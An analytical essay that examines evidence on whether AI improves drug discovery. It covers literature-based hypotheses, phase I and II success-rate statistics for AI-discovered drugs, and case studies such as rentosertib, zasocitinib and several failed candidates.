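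Amodei also doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because too many things would have to go right the first time. He thinks scientists will always have to repeat some experiments and designs to learn what they can't deduce. On his account, a far better reasoner would need fewer attempts, but many of its first attempts would still fail.

### When existing knowledge was enough

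*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes giving an AI only what scientists knew before a famous breakthrough and seeing whether it makes the same discovery. This would be one way to measure how far people fall short of what reasoning can achieve without new observations. In medicine, people have already found a few treatments by combining facts that others had published.

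Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found the classic examples of hypotheses that come from combining published findings. Raynaud's syndrome makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients tended to have thick blood, sticky platelets and blood vessels that tightened too readily. Papers on fish oil reported that it improved all three. The two groups of researchers barely read each other's work, and in 1986 Swanson, who had done no experiments, proposed that fish oil might help. In 1989, DiGiacomo and colleagues reported a small controlled trial in which fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease, but didn't help the other patients.

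In 1988, Swanson connected magnesium with migraine in a similar way, through 11 indirect links. Later trials had conflicting results. Peikert and colleagues (1996) found that attacks fell by 42% with magnesium and 16% with a placebo, while Pfaffenrath and colleagues (1996) found no benefit.

Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". OpenAI argues that there must be a great deal of it, because biomedicine has split into more than 20 fields whose specialists struggle to understand each other, and that an AI can learn from all of them. OpenAI sells such systems, but the argument is reasonable. However, almost any two subjects are both linked to some third subject, so this kind of search turns up a huge number of possible links. People remember the ones that worked, and nobody has a good count of the rest.

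BenevolentAI, a British company, found a treatment for COVID-19 in this way. In a letter to *The Lancet* on February 4, 2020, less than four weeks after the virus's genome came out, Richardson and colleagues proposed baricitinib, Eli Lilly's pill for rheumatoid arthritis. The company had a knowledge graph, a large database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases, some of them extracted from scientific papers by machine learning. Its scientists used it to look for ways to keep the virus out of lung cells and settled on AAK1, an enzyme that helps cells take in material from outside. The database contained 378 AAK1 blockers, of which 47 were approved medicines, and six of those blocked the enzyme strongly. Some of the six were cancer drugs that would be too toxic at the necessary dose. Baricitinib looked suitable at its normal dose and would also reduce inflammation.

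Three large trials then tested baricitinib in hospital patients. ACTT-2, a US government trial, gave everyone the antiviral drug remdesivir and half of them baricitinib as well. Lilly ran COV-BARRIER, and researchers at Oxford ran RECOVERY.

| Trial | Patients | Died within 28 days with baricitinib | Died within 28 days without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8.1% | 13.1% |
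| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12% | 14% |

In ACTT-2, patients on baricitinib recovered about a day sooner, but the difference in deaths could have been due to chance. COV-BARRIER missed its primary endpoint, which combined death with needing more help to breathe. RECOVERY, the largest trial, found a smaller but fairly convincing benefit. The FDA approved baricitinib for COVID-19 in May 2022.

This is a success for reasoning from existing knowledge, but the reasoning may have been partly wrong. When scientists gave baricitinib to infected monkeys, it reduced inflammation in the lungs but not the amount of virus. The drug probably helps patients by calming the immune system, as other COVID-19 treatments do, rather than by keeping the virus out of cells. BenevolentAI could also rely on years of earlier trials in arthritis patients, which had established a tolerable dose.

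Other proposals based on existing knowledge failed. RECOVERY also tested hydroxychloroquine, the HIV drug combination lopinavir–ritonavir, azithromycin, colchicine and aspirin. There were sensible arguments for each, but none reduced deaths. The steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%, although the World Health Organization had advised against routine steroid use in January 2020. Doctors could use existing knowledge to draw up a good list of drugs to try, but they needed the trials to find out which ones worked. Szalay wrote in 2023 that using AI to find new uses for old drugs had generally not been very successful.

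### Mathematics needs no patients

If a mathematical statement has a proof, the axioms already contain all the evidence needed to settle it. The information ceiling is therefore certainty, and the only obstacle is finding the proof. AI systems solved many famous open problems in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which held that a certain kind of map made from polynomials can always be reversed by another such map. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

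These results are strong evidence that people were far below the limit of what reasoning can achieve in mathematics, as Yudkowsky would expect. They reveal much less about drugs, because a drug's success usually depends on an unmeasured fact about the world, and none of the proofs did.

Even in mathematics, most attempts failed. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, which happens to be close to the success rate of drug candidates. But each failure used only some computing time, and anyone who could follow a proof could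 check it without running a trial. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error.

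## Do AI-discovered drugs do better in phase I?

AI-discovered drugs seem to pass phase I more often than other drugs. The usual evidence is a 2024 count by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, in which 21 of 24 drugs (87.5%) succeeded, compared with a historical rate they put at 40–65%. In 2026 the data company IQVIA reported a 75% rate for small companies using AI. Neither count shows that these drugs are more likely to help patients.

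### BCG's count

Jayatunga and colleagues studied "AI-native" biotech firms, which built their research around AI from the start. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* (Lopes, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75 molecules from such firms had entered trials since 2015, about half of them for cancer. The number was growing by more than 60% a year, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* (2024). By the end of 2023, 24 of the molecules had finished phase I, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. Ten had finished phase II, and four of those had succeeded.

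The count mixed several uses of AI. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* describes how BCG sorted the molecules by whether AI had picked the target, designed the molecule, or found a new use for an existing drug. An existing drug should be more likely to pass phase I, because people have taken it before.

BCG then estimated that, if its success rates held, a candidate's chance of getting from phase I to approval would rise from 5–10% to 9–18%, according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024). ProMarket points out that no AI-discovered drug had a phase III record, so BCG assumed they would do as well in phase III as other drugs. Dimensions' *AI discovered drugs and the future of pharma R&D* quotes BCG's warning that the estimate takes the success rates "at face value".

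BCG has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice to drug companies. The Wellcome Trust also paid it to write *Unlocking the Potential of AI in Drug Discovery*, by Rodriguez, Meier and colleagues, including Jayatunga. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, on BCG's website, Jayanth interprets the count optimistically and suggests that AI could improve results further, especially in phases II and III.

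### IQVIA's comparison

IQVIA compared AI-enabled programs at small companies with other programs at companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programs passed phase I, which Roland, a research director there, calls a substantial advantage. In phase II, the AI-enabled programs did about as well as the others. Too few of them had reached the end of phase III for IQVIA to analyze.

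This is a fairer comparison than BCG's because it compares small companies with other small companies, and large ones may run phase I differently. IQVIA also checked that AI had played a part in each program instead of relying on companies' own claims.

But Roland gives neither the number of programs nor the comparison group's success rate, and says only that the AI group was relatively small. The uncertainty in the AI group's success rate depends heavily on the number of programs. If 15 of 20 programs passed, the true rate could plausibly be from 53% to 89%, compared with 63% to 84% if 45 of 60 passed. The overview of IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) lists the higher success rates as a key finding but doesn't give these numbers either.

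IQVIA sells services for running clinical trials, from phase I to studies of drugs already on the market. It therefore benefits when optimism leads companies to start more trials, although it is paid for a trial whether or not AI found the drug.

Other publications disagree about whether AI-discovered drugs do better. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, which sells data to investors, puts the phase I success rate of AI-native companies at 80–90%. BCG published the same range, so PitchBook's figure probably adds little new evidence. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, also reports an advantage in phase I but warns that it may not last into later trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review, concludes that AI-discovered drugs advance through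 trials at about the same rate as other drugs.

### How much 24 drugs can show

The true success rates are very uncertain because the samples are so small. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well, is about 69% to 96% for 21 successes in 24 and about 17% to 69% for 4 successes in 10.

The phase I interval lies just above BCG's historical range of 40–65%, so luck alone would be a poor explanation if that range is right. A more direct way to see this is to suppose that AI makes no difference, pick a baseline, and calculate how often 24 ordinary drugs would do at least as well:

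| Assumed true success rate in phase I | Where the rate comes from | Chance of 21 or more successes in 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Bottom of BCG's historical range | About 2 in a million |
| 47.3% | Citeline, 2014–2023 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 65% | Top of BCG's historical range | 1.3% |
| 66.4% | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | 1.9% |
| 75% | Roughly the industry's rate in 2006–2008 | 11.5% |

How impressive the result is therefore depends on the baseline. It would be almost impossible to get 21 of 24 by luck at Citeline's recent average success rate, but only mildly surprising at the industry's higher rate in 2006–2008, when companies used phase I mainly as a safety check. If AI companies still use phase I that way, the 2006–2008 rate is the right baseline for them.

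BCG's result is also compatible with IQVIA's. If the true rate for AI-discovered drugs is 75%, a group of 24 drugs would do at least as well as BCG's about one time in nine.

These calculations treat each drug as an independent attempt, which overstates how much 24 results can show. Drugs from the same company often share methods, managers and attitudes to risk, so they may succeed or fail together. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, the first three AI-designed candidates to enter human trials all came from one company, Exscientia.

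The phase II sample, with four successes in ten drugs, is too small to support any conclusion. BCG considered the 40% success rate about normal, while PitchBook compared it with an industry average of 29% and saw an improvement. Ten ordinary drugs would have a 30% chance of producing four or more successes if the true rate were Citeline's 28.0%, and a 20% chance of producing four or fewer if it were the 58.3% that Wong and colleagues found. The result would not be surprising under either rate.

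AI-discovered drugs may fall back to the ordinary success rate in phase II, as commentators often say, but BCG's data include too few drugs to establish this. Four successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of 20%, which would be a disaster, or 60%, which would be a great improvement.

### Why more of them might pass

BCG's explanation is that AI produces better molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design for difficult cancer targets, agrees, arguing that phase I mostly tests the molecule, while phase II mostly tests the target. Chemists have measured the safety and pharmacokinetics of many molecules, so machine-learning systems have plenty of data to learn from.

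Better molecules are unlikely to explain the whole difference. In Citeline's data, 52.7% of candidates dropped out in phase I, compared with 12.5% of the AI-discovered ones in BCG's count. For better molecules to explain that whole gap, faults in the molecule would have to cause at least three-quarters of ordinary phase I losses. But companies also drop drugs in phase I because they see no early sign of benefit, as Citeline explains, or because their business plans change. Poor pharmacokinetics, which is a fault in the molecule, had already become a fairly minor cause of failure by 2000.

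The choice of targets probably matters a good deal. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) describes a critique by Bender and colleagues, who argue that AI programs tend to favor established biology and chemistry, which lowers the risk in phase I. This fits Roland's report that the largest share of the AI-enabled programs in IQVIA's data used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target, while fewer used AI to find the target.

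A familiar target would help a team without AI just as much. AI-discovered drugs should therefore be compared with other new drugs against equally familiar targets. BCG compared the AI-discovered drugs with industry averages, and IQVIA matched companies by type and size, so neither comparison controls for target familiarity.

The mix of diseases doesn't explain the result and may even make it slightly more impressive, because cancer drugs do badly in phase I. Singhera and colleagues cite a 64.7% failure rate for them in 2017–2025. About half of BCG's 75 molecules were for cancer, compared with 42% of the drug-disease pairs that Wong and colleagues studied. That difference would lower the expected success rate by less than two percentage points. But the 24 molecules with known results may have included a smaller share of cancer drugs than the full 75.

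Unreported failures could matter more. Much of BCG's data came from what companies chose to disclose, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*. A company has good reason to announce a success quickly, but it can leave a failed drug on its website for months or stop mentioning it. Of the 75 molecules, 51 had no phase I result in BCG's count. Most were probably still in trials, but if eight had failed without an announcement, the success rate would fall from 87.5% to 66%, close to the top of BCG's historical range.

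Small companies may also be more willing to continue with a weak drug. A company with two candidates may have to continue or close, while a large company with 50 can drop one after a mediocre phase I trial and spend the money on another. IQVIA's comparison partly deals with this, because it compared AI companies with other small companies. AI companies may still have found it easier to pay for the next trial, because venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into them this decade (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*).

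If AI companies were only letting weaker drugs through, those drugs should fail in phase II instead. Suppose an AI company passes 87.5% of its candidates in phase I while other companies pass 47.3%, but it has no more good drugs than they do. Its phase II success rate would then fall from 28% to about 15%:

0.280 × 0.473 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.151

If the true success rate were 15%, four or more successes in ten would happen only about 5% of the time. Roland makes the same argument from IQVIA's data, in which AI-enabled programs succeeded in phase II at least as often as other programs. Both samples are small, but together they suggest that leniency isn't the main reason for the high phase I rate.

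The advantage in phase I is therefore probably real but smaller than the gap between 47% and 87.5%. AI seems to help chemists make molecules that people tolerate, and the companies using it have often chosen targets that were already fairly safe. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these two effects.

### The dispute over the label

Companies call a drug AI-discovered whether AI directed the whole discovery process or only helped find a promising molecule, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*.

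Because "AI-discovered" is a loose label, people can apply it to drugs that succeed and withhold it from those that fail. BenevolentAI, the company that proposed baricitinib for COVID-19, says its failed eczema drug did not come from its AI method for finding targets, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. Supporters of AI point out that Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine and an immune-system drug from Nimbus Therapeutics were developed using AI to some degree, although neither company markets its product as AI-designed.

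Both arguments could be correct. BenevolentAI's failure is weak evidence about a method its scientists didn't use. But a few decisions about which drugs to count can substantially change a success rate based on so few drugs. Removing one of BCG's six phase II failures and adding two successes from elsewhere would raise the rate from 40% (4 of 10) to 55% (6 of 11).

BCG limited this problem by starting from a list of AI-native companies and counting all their drugs, whatever the result. But large drug companies also use AI, and their drugs end up in the comparison group. If AI helps them too, the comparison will understate its benefit. IQVIA's method of checking each program is better in principle, as long as the checkers don't know how the trial ended. Roland doesn't say whether they knew.

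The word "success" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a drug appeared safe in phase I or that it moved on to phase II. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* recounts that DSP-1181, a psychiatric drug that Exscientia designed with a Japanese partner, had a good safety record in phase I but was dropped by its developers anyway, so it succeeded only in the first sense. Citeline used the second meaning for its 47.3% figure. Any comparison with that figure has to count AI-discovered drugs that don't move on to phase II as failures, even if companies dropped them for business reasons.

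### Why phase II matters more

Suppose that AI really does raise phase I success from 47.3% to 87.5% and changes nothing else. Using Citeline's rates for the later stages, the likelihood of approval would be:

0.875 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.124

That is about 12%, up from 6.7%. With IQVIA's 75% it would be about 10.6%. Either would be a large improvement for an industry whose failure rate has barely changed in sixty years.

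But this would save less money than it seems to. Of 1,000 ordinary candidates, 473 reach phase II and 67 win approval. Of 1,000 AI-discovered candidates, 875 would reach phase II and about 124 would win approval. In both cases, companies have to take about seven drugs into phase II for each approval. AI would reduce the number of molecules they need to start with, but they would still need as many phase II and phase III trials per approved drug, and they spend most of their money on those trials.

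Even if every candidate passed phase I, the likelihood of approval would reach only 14.1%, compared with 23.9% if every candidate passed phase II instead.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Bender and colleagues, 2026), a critique in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, calls the evidence that AI has helped in the clinic "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz, a member of the team, explains that they modeled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different stages of drug development. Better clinical success, especially around phase II, had the largest effect. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of clearly labeled data for that task.

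Bender and colleagues show that people looking for a binding molecule consider only some of the properties a drug needs. A prediction program can therefore score very well on a standard test of binding without much improving the chance that a patient benefits.

The data can mislead a model even about simple properties. Bender and colleagues describe an attempt to find the chemical features that make a substance taste bitter. The method picked out pieces of sugar rings. Many bitter substances come from plants and other living things, which often attach sugars to their molecules, so the rings were common in the bitter group but didn't explain the bitterness well. A chemist would notice that mistake at once, but similar biases are harder to spot in drug data, for example because chemists tend to make and test many close relatives of a molecule they already like.

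Biological measurements are even harder to combine. The same molecule can behave differently in another type of cell, at another dose, or sometimes in another laboratory running what looks like the same experiment. Shaywitz warns that pooling such results in one large dataset can therefore be misleading. He and his co-authors think researchers often don't know how the things they can easily measure relate to what happens in patients.

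The critique doesn't show that AI has no effect in phase II. Its question is why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in the productivity statistics, but those statistics would be slow to show an effect. Work on most drugs now in phase II started before current AI systems existed, and few of those drugs count as AI-discovered. A real improvement among small AI companies could also be too small to move the industry's average.

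The obvious reply to the critics is that drug development takes a long time. According to Primack and Rychlewski, the critics answer that many supporters of AI had promised to make it much shorter. This is a fair criticism of the promises, but it isn't evidence about whether the drugs work.

Investors who replied to the critique accepted much of it. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will transform the industry once researchers have more data from cells and populations and regulation is faster. He thereby largely conceded the point about missing data. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital stressed the high cost of phase II and III trials. He fears that companies will use AI for easier jobs, such as statistics and writing documents for the FDA, rather than for the harder work of setting up hundreds of trial sites and recruiting patients.

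More phase II results would do the most to settle the question. If the true phase II success rate of AI-discovered drugs is 40%, researchers would need results from about 116 drugs to have an 80% chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that it is higher than Citeline's 28%. That is roughly twelve times as many drugs as BCG had.

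## How have AI-discovered drugs fared when tested for benefit?

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed partly with machine learning, has clearly helped patients in large trials. Rentosertib, a lung drug whose target and molecule both came from AI, has done well in one small trial. At least four other AI-discovered drugs have failed. As of late 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

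A success rate based on so few drugs would mean little. It is more useful to look at what AI contributed to each drug and how much people already knew about its target.

### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Even with treatment, patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, according to PharmaVoice.

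In 2019, Insilico's software ranked an enzyme called TNIK as its top target for IPF. The software had combined biological measurements with the text of scientific papers and grants to look for genes involved in both scarring and aging. *AI Meets IPF*, a post by the company's scientists on Springer Nature Communities, explains that cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years. Scientists also knew that TNIK affected TGF-β, one of the main signals behind scarring, but nobody had tested a TNIK blocker in patients with fibrosis. The software had made a sensible connection between existing findings, much as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Insilico had no earlier drug, and apparently no protective gene variant, to show that blocking TNIK would help people.

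A second AI program designed the molecule. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the program proposed structures that would form a hydrogen bond with one part of the enzyme and fill a deep pocket nearby with a greasy group. Insilico had a candidate by February 2021, about 18 months after choosing the target. Santoro (2026), in ProMarket, puts the cost at roughly $2.6 million. The drug then went through a phase I trial in 78 healthy people, described in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. It also went through another phase I trial in China.

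The first trial in patients enrolled 71 people with IPF at sites in China (21 by Insilico's first count, 22 by a later one). For 12 weeks, 17 patients took a placebo and three groups of 18 took rentosertib: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. About half the patients also took one of the two standard IPF drugs. Safety was the primary endpoint, and benefit was a secondary one.

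Researchers measured lung function by forced vital capacity, the most air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The two 30 mg groups did less well than the 60 mg group, which is slightly odd for the patients who took 30 mg twice a day, because their daily total was also 60 mg.

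The difference between 60 mg and placebo is 118.7 mL. A rough calculation from the two published intervals gives a 95% confidence interval for that difference of about −10 to 250 mL, so the trial can't quite rule out that the drug has no effect. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three groups, and the best result from several small groups tends to overstate the true effect.

One patient may have changed the result a good deal. In November 2024, Insilico announced that the placebo group had lost 62.3 mL, as reported in Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. The journal article in 2025 gave 20.3 mL. It also included an analysis without two people, one on placebo and one on the lowest dose, whose lung capacity had differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of the trial. If Insilico's first figure left out the placebo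 patient, that person's change during the trial must have been:

(17 × −20.3) − (16 × −62.3) ≈ +652 mL

Nobody with IPF gains that much on a placebo, but a faulty starting measurement could make it look as if a patient had. If that happened, this one reading lowered the drug's apparent benefit from about 161 mL to 119 mL.

The blood tests are more encouraging. COL1A1, a protein involved in scarring, fell most in the 60 mg group, and patients whose COL1A1 fell further tended to gain more lung capacity. The drug therefore probably affected the scarring process. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from the Beijing hospital that led the trial, reports that 14.8% of patients had diarrhea and 14.8% had abnormal liver function, and that these problems went away when patients stopped the drug. Zuojun Xu, the lead investigator, warned in a statement from Insilico Medicine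 (2025) that the groups were small and that larger studies must confirm the findings.

Other IPF drugs have looked this good in small trials and then failed. Ziritaxestat beat placebo by about 95 mL after 12 weeks in 23 patients, but two phase III trials with 1,306 patients found no benefit. Bexotegrast also looked promising after 12 weeks, and higher doses seemed to protect the lungs more, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Pliant stopped a larger trial of the drug in 2025 after patients taking it did worse than those on placebo. More recently, GRI-0621 beat placebo by 99 mL in a trial of 35 patients, according to HCPLive's *GRI-0621 Improves FVC, Reduces Fibrotic Biomarkers in IPF* (2026). Rentosertib's result is good but not unusual for a small trial in this disease.

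Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9, 2026, that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase III trial. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers will take the drug or a placebo for a year. According to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, the company skipped phase IIb, the mid-sized trial that companies often use to settle the dose. The dose can matter a lot. In October 2026, Bristol Myers Squibb announced phase III results for admilparant, another new kind of IPF drug. Johnson (2026) reports in *ALOFT-IPF* that 60 mg twice a day significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but the effect of 120 mg was not statistically significant.

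Admilparant's trial had about 1,255 patients, nearly four times as many as rentosertib's. Rentosertib's trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 85 mL, assuming that Insilico splits its patients equally and that yearly changes in lung capacity have a standard deviation of about 270 mL, roughly what earlier IPF trials found. That is enough if rentosertib is as good as it looked in phase II, but may not be if it is only as good as nerandomilast, which the FDA approved for IPF in 2025 and which preserved about 70 mL over a year.

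*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Clinical Research News, 2026) reports that the company has scheduled first results for December 2029, with approval possible in September 2030.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib treats plaque psoriasis, in which an overactive immune system causes thick, scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on signals from an immune messenger called IL-23. Researchers already had excellent evidence for this target. Injected drugs against IL-23 worked well, people with certain TYK2 variants had less psoriasis, and in 2022 the FDA approved Sotyktu, a pill that blocks TYK2. In *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*, Chu calls Sotyktu the first drug in its class.

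Nimbus Therapeutics, an American company, found a better molecule with the help of computers. It assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulation, which uses the forces between atoms to estimate how tightly a molecule will bind. The Japanese company Takeda then bought the drug for $4 billion.

The phase III program for zasocitinib included nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). In the two main trials, 69–71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo.

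Takeda also ran a phase III trial of zasocitinib against Sotyktu. Stein Gold (2026), who led the trial, reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu. Stein Gold thinks zasocitinib did better because it is more selective for TYK2 and blocks IL-23 signals for longer. This is good evidence that careful molecular design can make a large difference to patients, at least when the target is right.

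It is unclear how much of the credit for zasocitinib belongs to AI. Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, has rejected the phrase "first AI-approved drug", according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nimbus used both physics simulation, which calculates from known laws, and machine learning, which finds patterns in data. Both are forms of reasoning before an experiment, so zasocitinib is relevant to whether intelligence makes first attempts succeed, even if it isn't called an AI drug.

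The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

### A different vaccine for every patient

AI also helps design intismeran autogene, a cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck. The companies read the DNA of a patient's tumor, and an algorithm picks up to 34 mutations that the immune system is likely to recognize. The vaccine contains mRNA instructions for making protein fragments with those mutations. Patients take it with Keytruda, an existing Merck drug that removes a brake on immune cells.

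In a trial of 157 people who had undergone surgery for melanoma, adding the vaccine to Keytruda reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 44%. By September 2026, the companies had announced that a phase III trial had also met its endpoints. Primack and Rychlewski call the vaccine perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but they see it more as a use of AI to make decisions for individual patients than to develop drugs.

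Each vaccine is a first attempt in the strictest sense, because nobody has taken that molecule before. But the algorithm chooses up to 34 mutations per patient, and the vaccine can still work if some choices are wrong. The trials also compared the vaccine with no vaccine, not with one whose mutations were chosen by a simpler method, so they show that the whole treatment works but not how much the AI added.

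### Four drugs that failed

BEN-2293 was an eczema ointment from BenevolentAI, the company that proposed baricitinib for COVID-19. It blocked the Trk receptors, which respond to nerve growth factors and seemed to contribute to both itching and inflammation. An earlier ointment that blocked one of these receptors had appeared to reduce itching in psoriasis, but no approved skin drug worked this way. BenevolentAI tested BEN-2293 in 91 people with mild to moderate eczema, who applied either the drug or a placebo twice a day for four weeks. In April 2023 it announced that the ointment was safe but reduced neither itching nor inflammation compared with placebo. The company had presented the drug as a product of its AI platform, but now says that AI didn't choose the target.

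REC-994 was the lead drug of Recursion, an American company that photographs cells and uses software to spot changes in them. The drug was for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. Scientists at the University of Utah took human blood-vessel cells and switched off one of the three genes that can each cause the inherited form of the disease when faulty. They then added about 2,100 known compounds to see which made the cells look healthy again. An antioxidant, later called REC-994, was among the most effective, and it also reduced the number of lesions in mice.

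Recursion gave REC-994 or a placebo to 62 patients for a year. The drug was safe, and lesions seemed to have shrunk on brain scans at the higher dose, but this apparent benefit disappeared with longer follow-up. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Scientists knew that a faulty gene caused the disease, but REC-994 removed harmful oxygen compounds that build up in the affected cells instead of correcting the gene. These compounds may be more a consequence of the disease than a cause.

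Another Recursion drug, REC-4881, looks more promising. Takeda made the molecule, and Recursion used AI to identify it as a possible treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease that fills the bowel with precancerous growths called polyps. PharmaVoice reports that the median patient's polyps shrank by 43% over three months. However, the trial has no placebo group and is due to finish in 2027.

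Verge Genomics developed VRG50635 to treat ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Verge chose the drug's target by using machine learning on gene activity in tissue from people who had died of ALS, whereas many companies choose targets from experiments in mice. The target was PIKfyve, an enzyme that helps cells sort and dispose of waste. Other scientists had found that blocking PIKfyve helped nerve cells grown from patients' cells survive. Verge ended the program in late 2024 because the drug showed no benefit in an early trial in patients.

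Verge's failure is a warning that human data may not solve the problem. Tissue taken after death shows the end of a disease that lasted for years. Many differences between sick and healthy tissue are effects of the damage, so better human data may still not help researchers find the cause.

SGR-2921 was a leukemia drug from Schrödinger, a company that sells molecular simulation software. It blocked CDC7, an enzyme that cells need to start copying their DNA. Other companies had tried CDC7 blockers in cancer patients, but none had won approval. Schrödinger tested the drug in a phase I trial in people with acute myeloid leukemia whose earlier treatments had failed. It stopped the trial in August 2025 after concluding that the drug had contributed to two patients' deaths.

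The company had seen signs that SGR-2921 was acting against the leukemia, so the drug's problem was safety more than efficacy. It may have been dangerous because healthy cells also need to copy their DNA, or because it had some other effect that nobody predicted. A small trial without a comparison group can't show which.

### Does the target matter more than the AI?

AI contributed something different to each drug, and the evidence for the targets differed even more:

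| Drug | What AI helped to choose | Evidence for the target before the first trial in patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Molecule | Human genetics and other drugs that worked in patients | Clear benefit in phase III |
| Intismeran | Mutations for each patient | Strong for the general approach, little for any one mutation | Met its endpoints in phase III |
| Rentosertib | Target and molecule | Cells and animals | Promising in a small trial; phase III under way |
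| BEN-2293 | Disputed | Laboratory work and a hint from a similar ointment | No benefit |
| REC-994 | New use for a known compound | Cells and mice | Early hint of benefit disappeared |
| VRG50635 | Target | Patients' tissue and cells | No benefit |
| SGR-2921 | Molecule | Laboratory work; similar drugs never approved | Stopped after two deaths |

These results fit the idea that a drug's success depends mainly on how well people already understood its target. Zasocitinib, the clearest success, had the best-supported target. Baricitinib also fits, since it probably helped COVID-19 patients by reducing inflammation, which doctors already knew it could do. Santoro and Koller both think AI has helped much more with designing molecules than with choosing targets.

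Schrödinger provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It helped to found Nimbus, and its software helped to design zasocitinib. Similar methods therefore produced a very successful psoriasis drug against a proven target and a dangerous leukemia drug against an unproven one. The diseases are very different, though, and doctors accept much harsher side effects in leukemia than in psoriasis.

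These cases are too few to prove the pattern. Excluding rentosertib, which has no final result, and intismeran, which has no single target, leaves one success and four failures. Even if the evidence for the target made no difference, there would be a one in five chance that the one success was the drug with the proven target. Much more of the evidence that targets matter comes from the thousands of programs that Minikel and colleagues studied.

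The table also can't show whether AI helps, because every drug in it was developed with AI. Drugs developed without AI usually fail against unproven targets too, though admilparant shows that they sometimes succeed. Rentosertib matters so much because it is the only drug here that has reached phase III with a new target proposed by AI. If it works, it will show that software can sometimes find a good target in existing data, but not how often.

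### The delay between design and verdict

Years ago, scientists used much weaker AI to design the drugs whose trial results are now coming out. The screen that found REC-994 dates from before 2015, and Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020. Insilico chose TNIK before AlphaFold 2 existed and more than three years before ChatGPT's release. These drugs' trial results therefore can't show what 2026 models can do.

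Most of rentosertib's development time comes after the molecule was designed. Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* dates the choice of target to 2019, the candidate to February 2021 and the last patient's visit to August 2024. If China's drug regulator approves the drug in September 2030, as Insilico hopes, development will have taken about 11 years. AI chose the target and designed the molecule in 18 months, about a seventh of that time. Cutting those 18 months to one day would bring approval forward only to early 2029.

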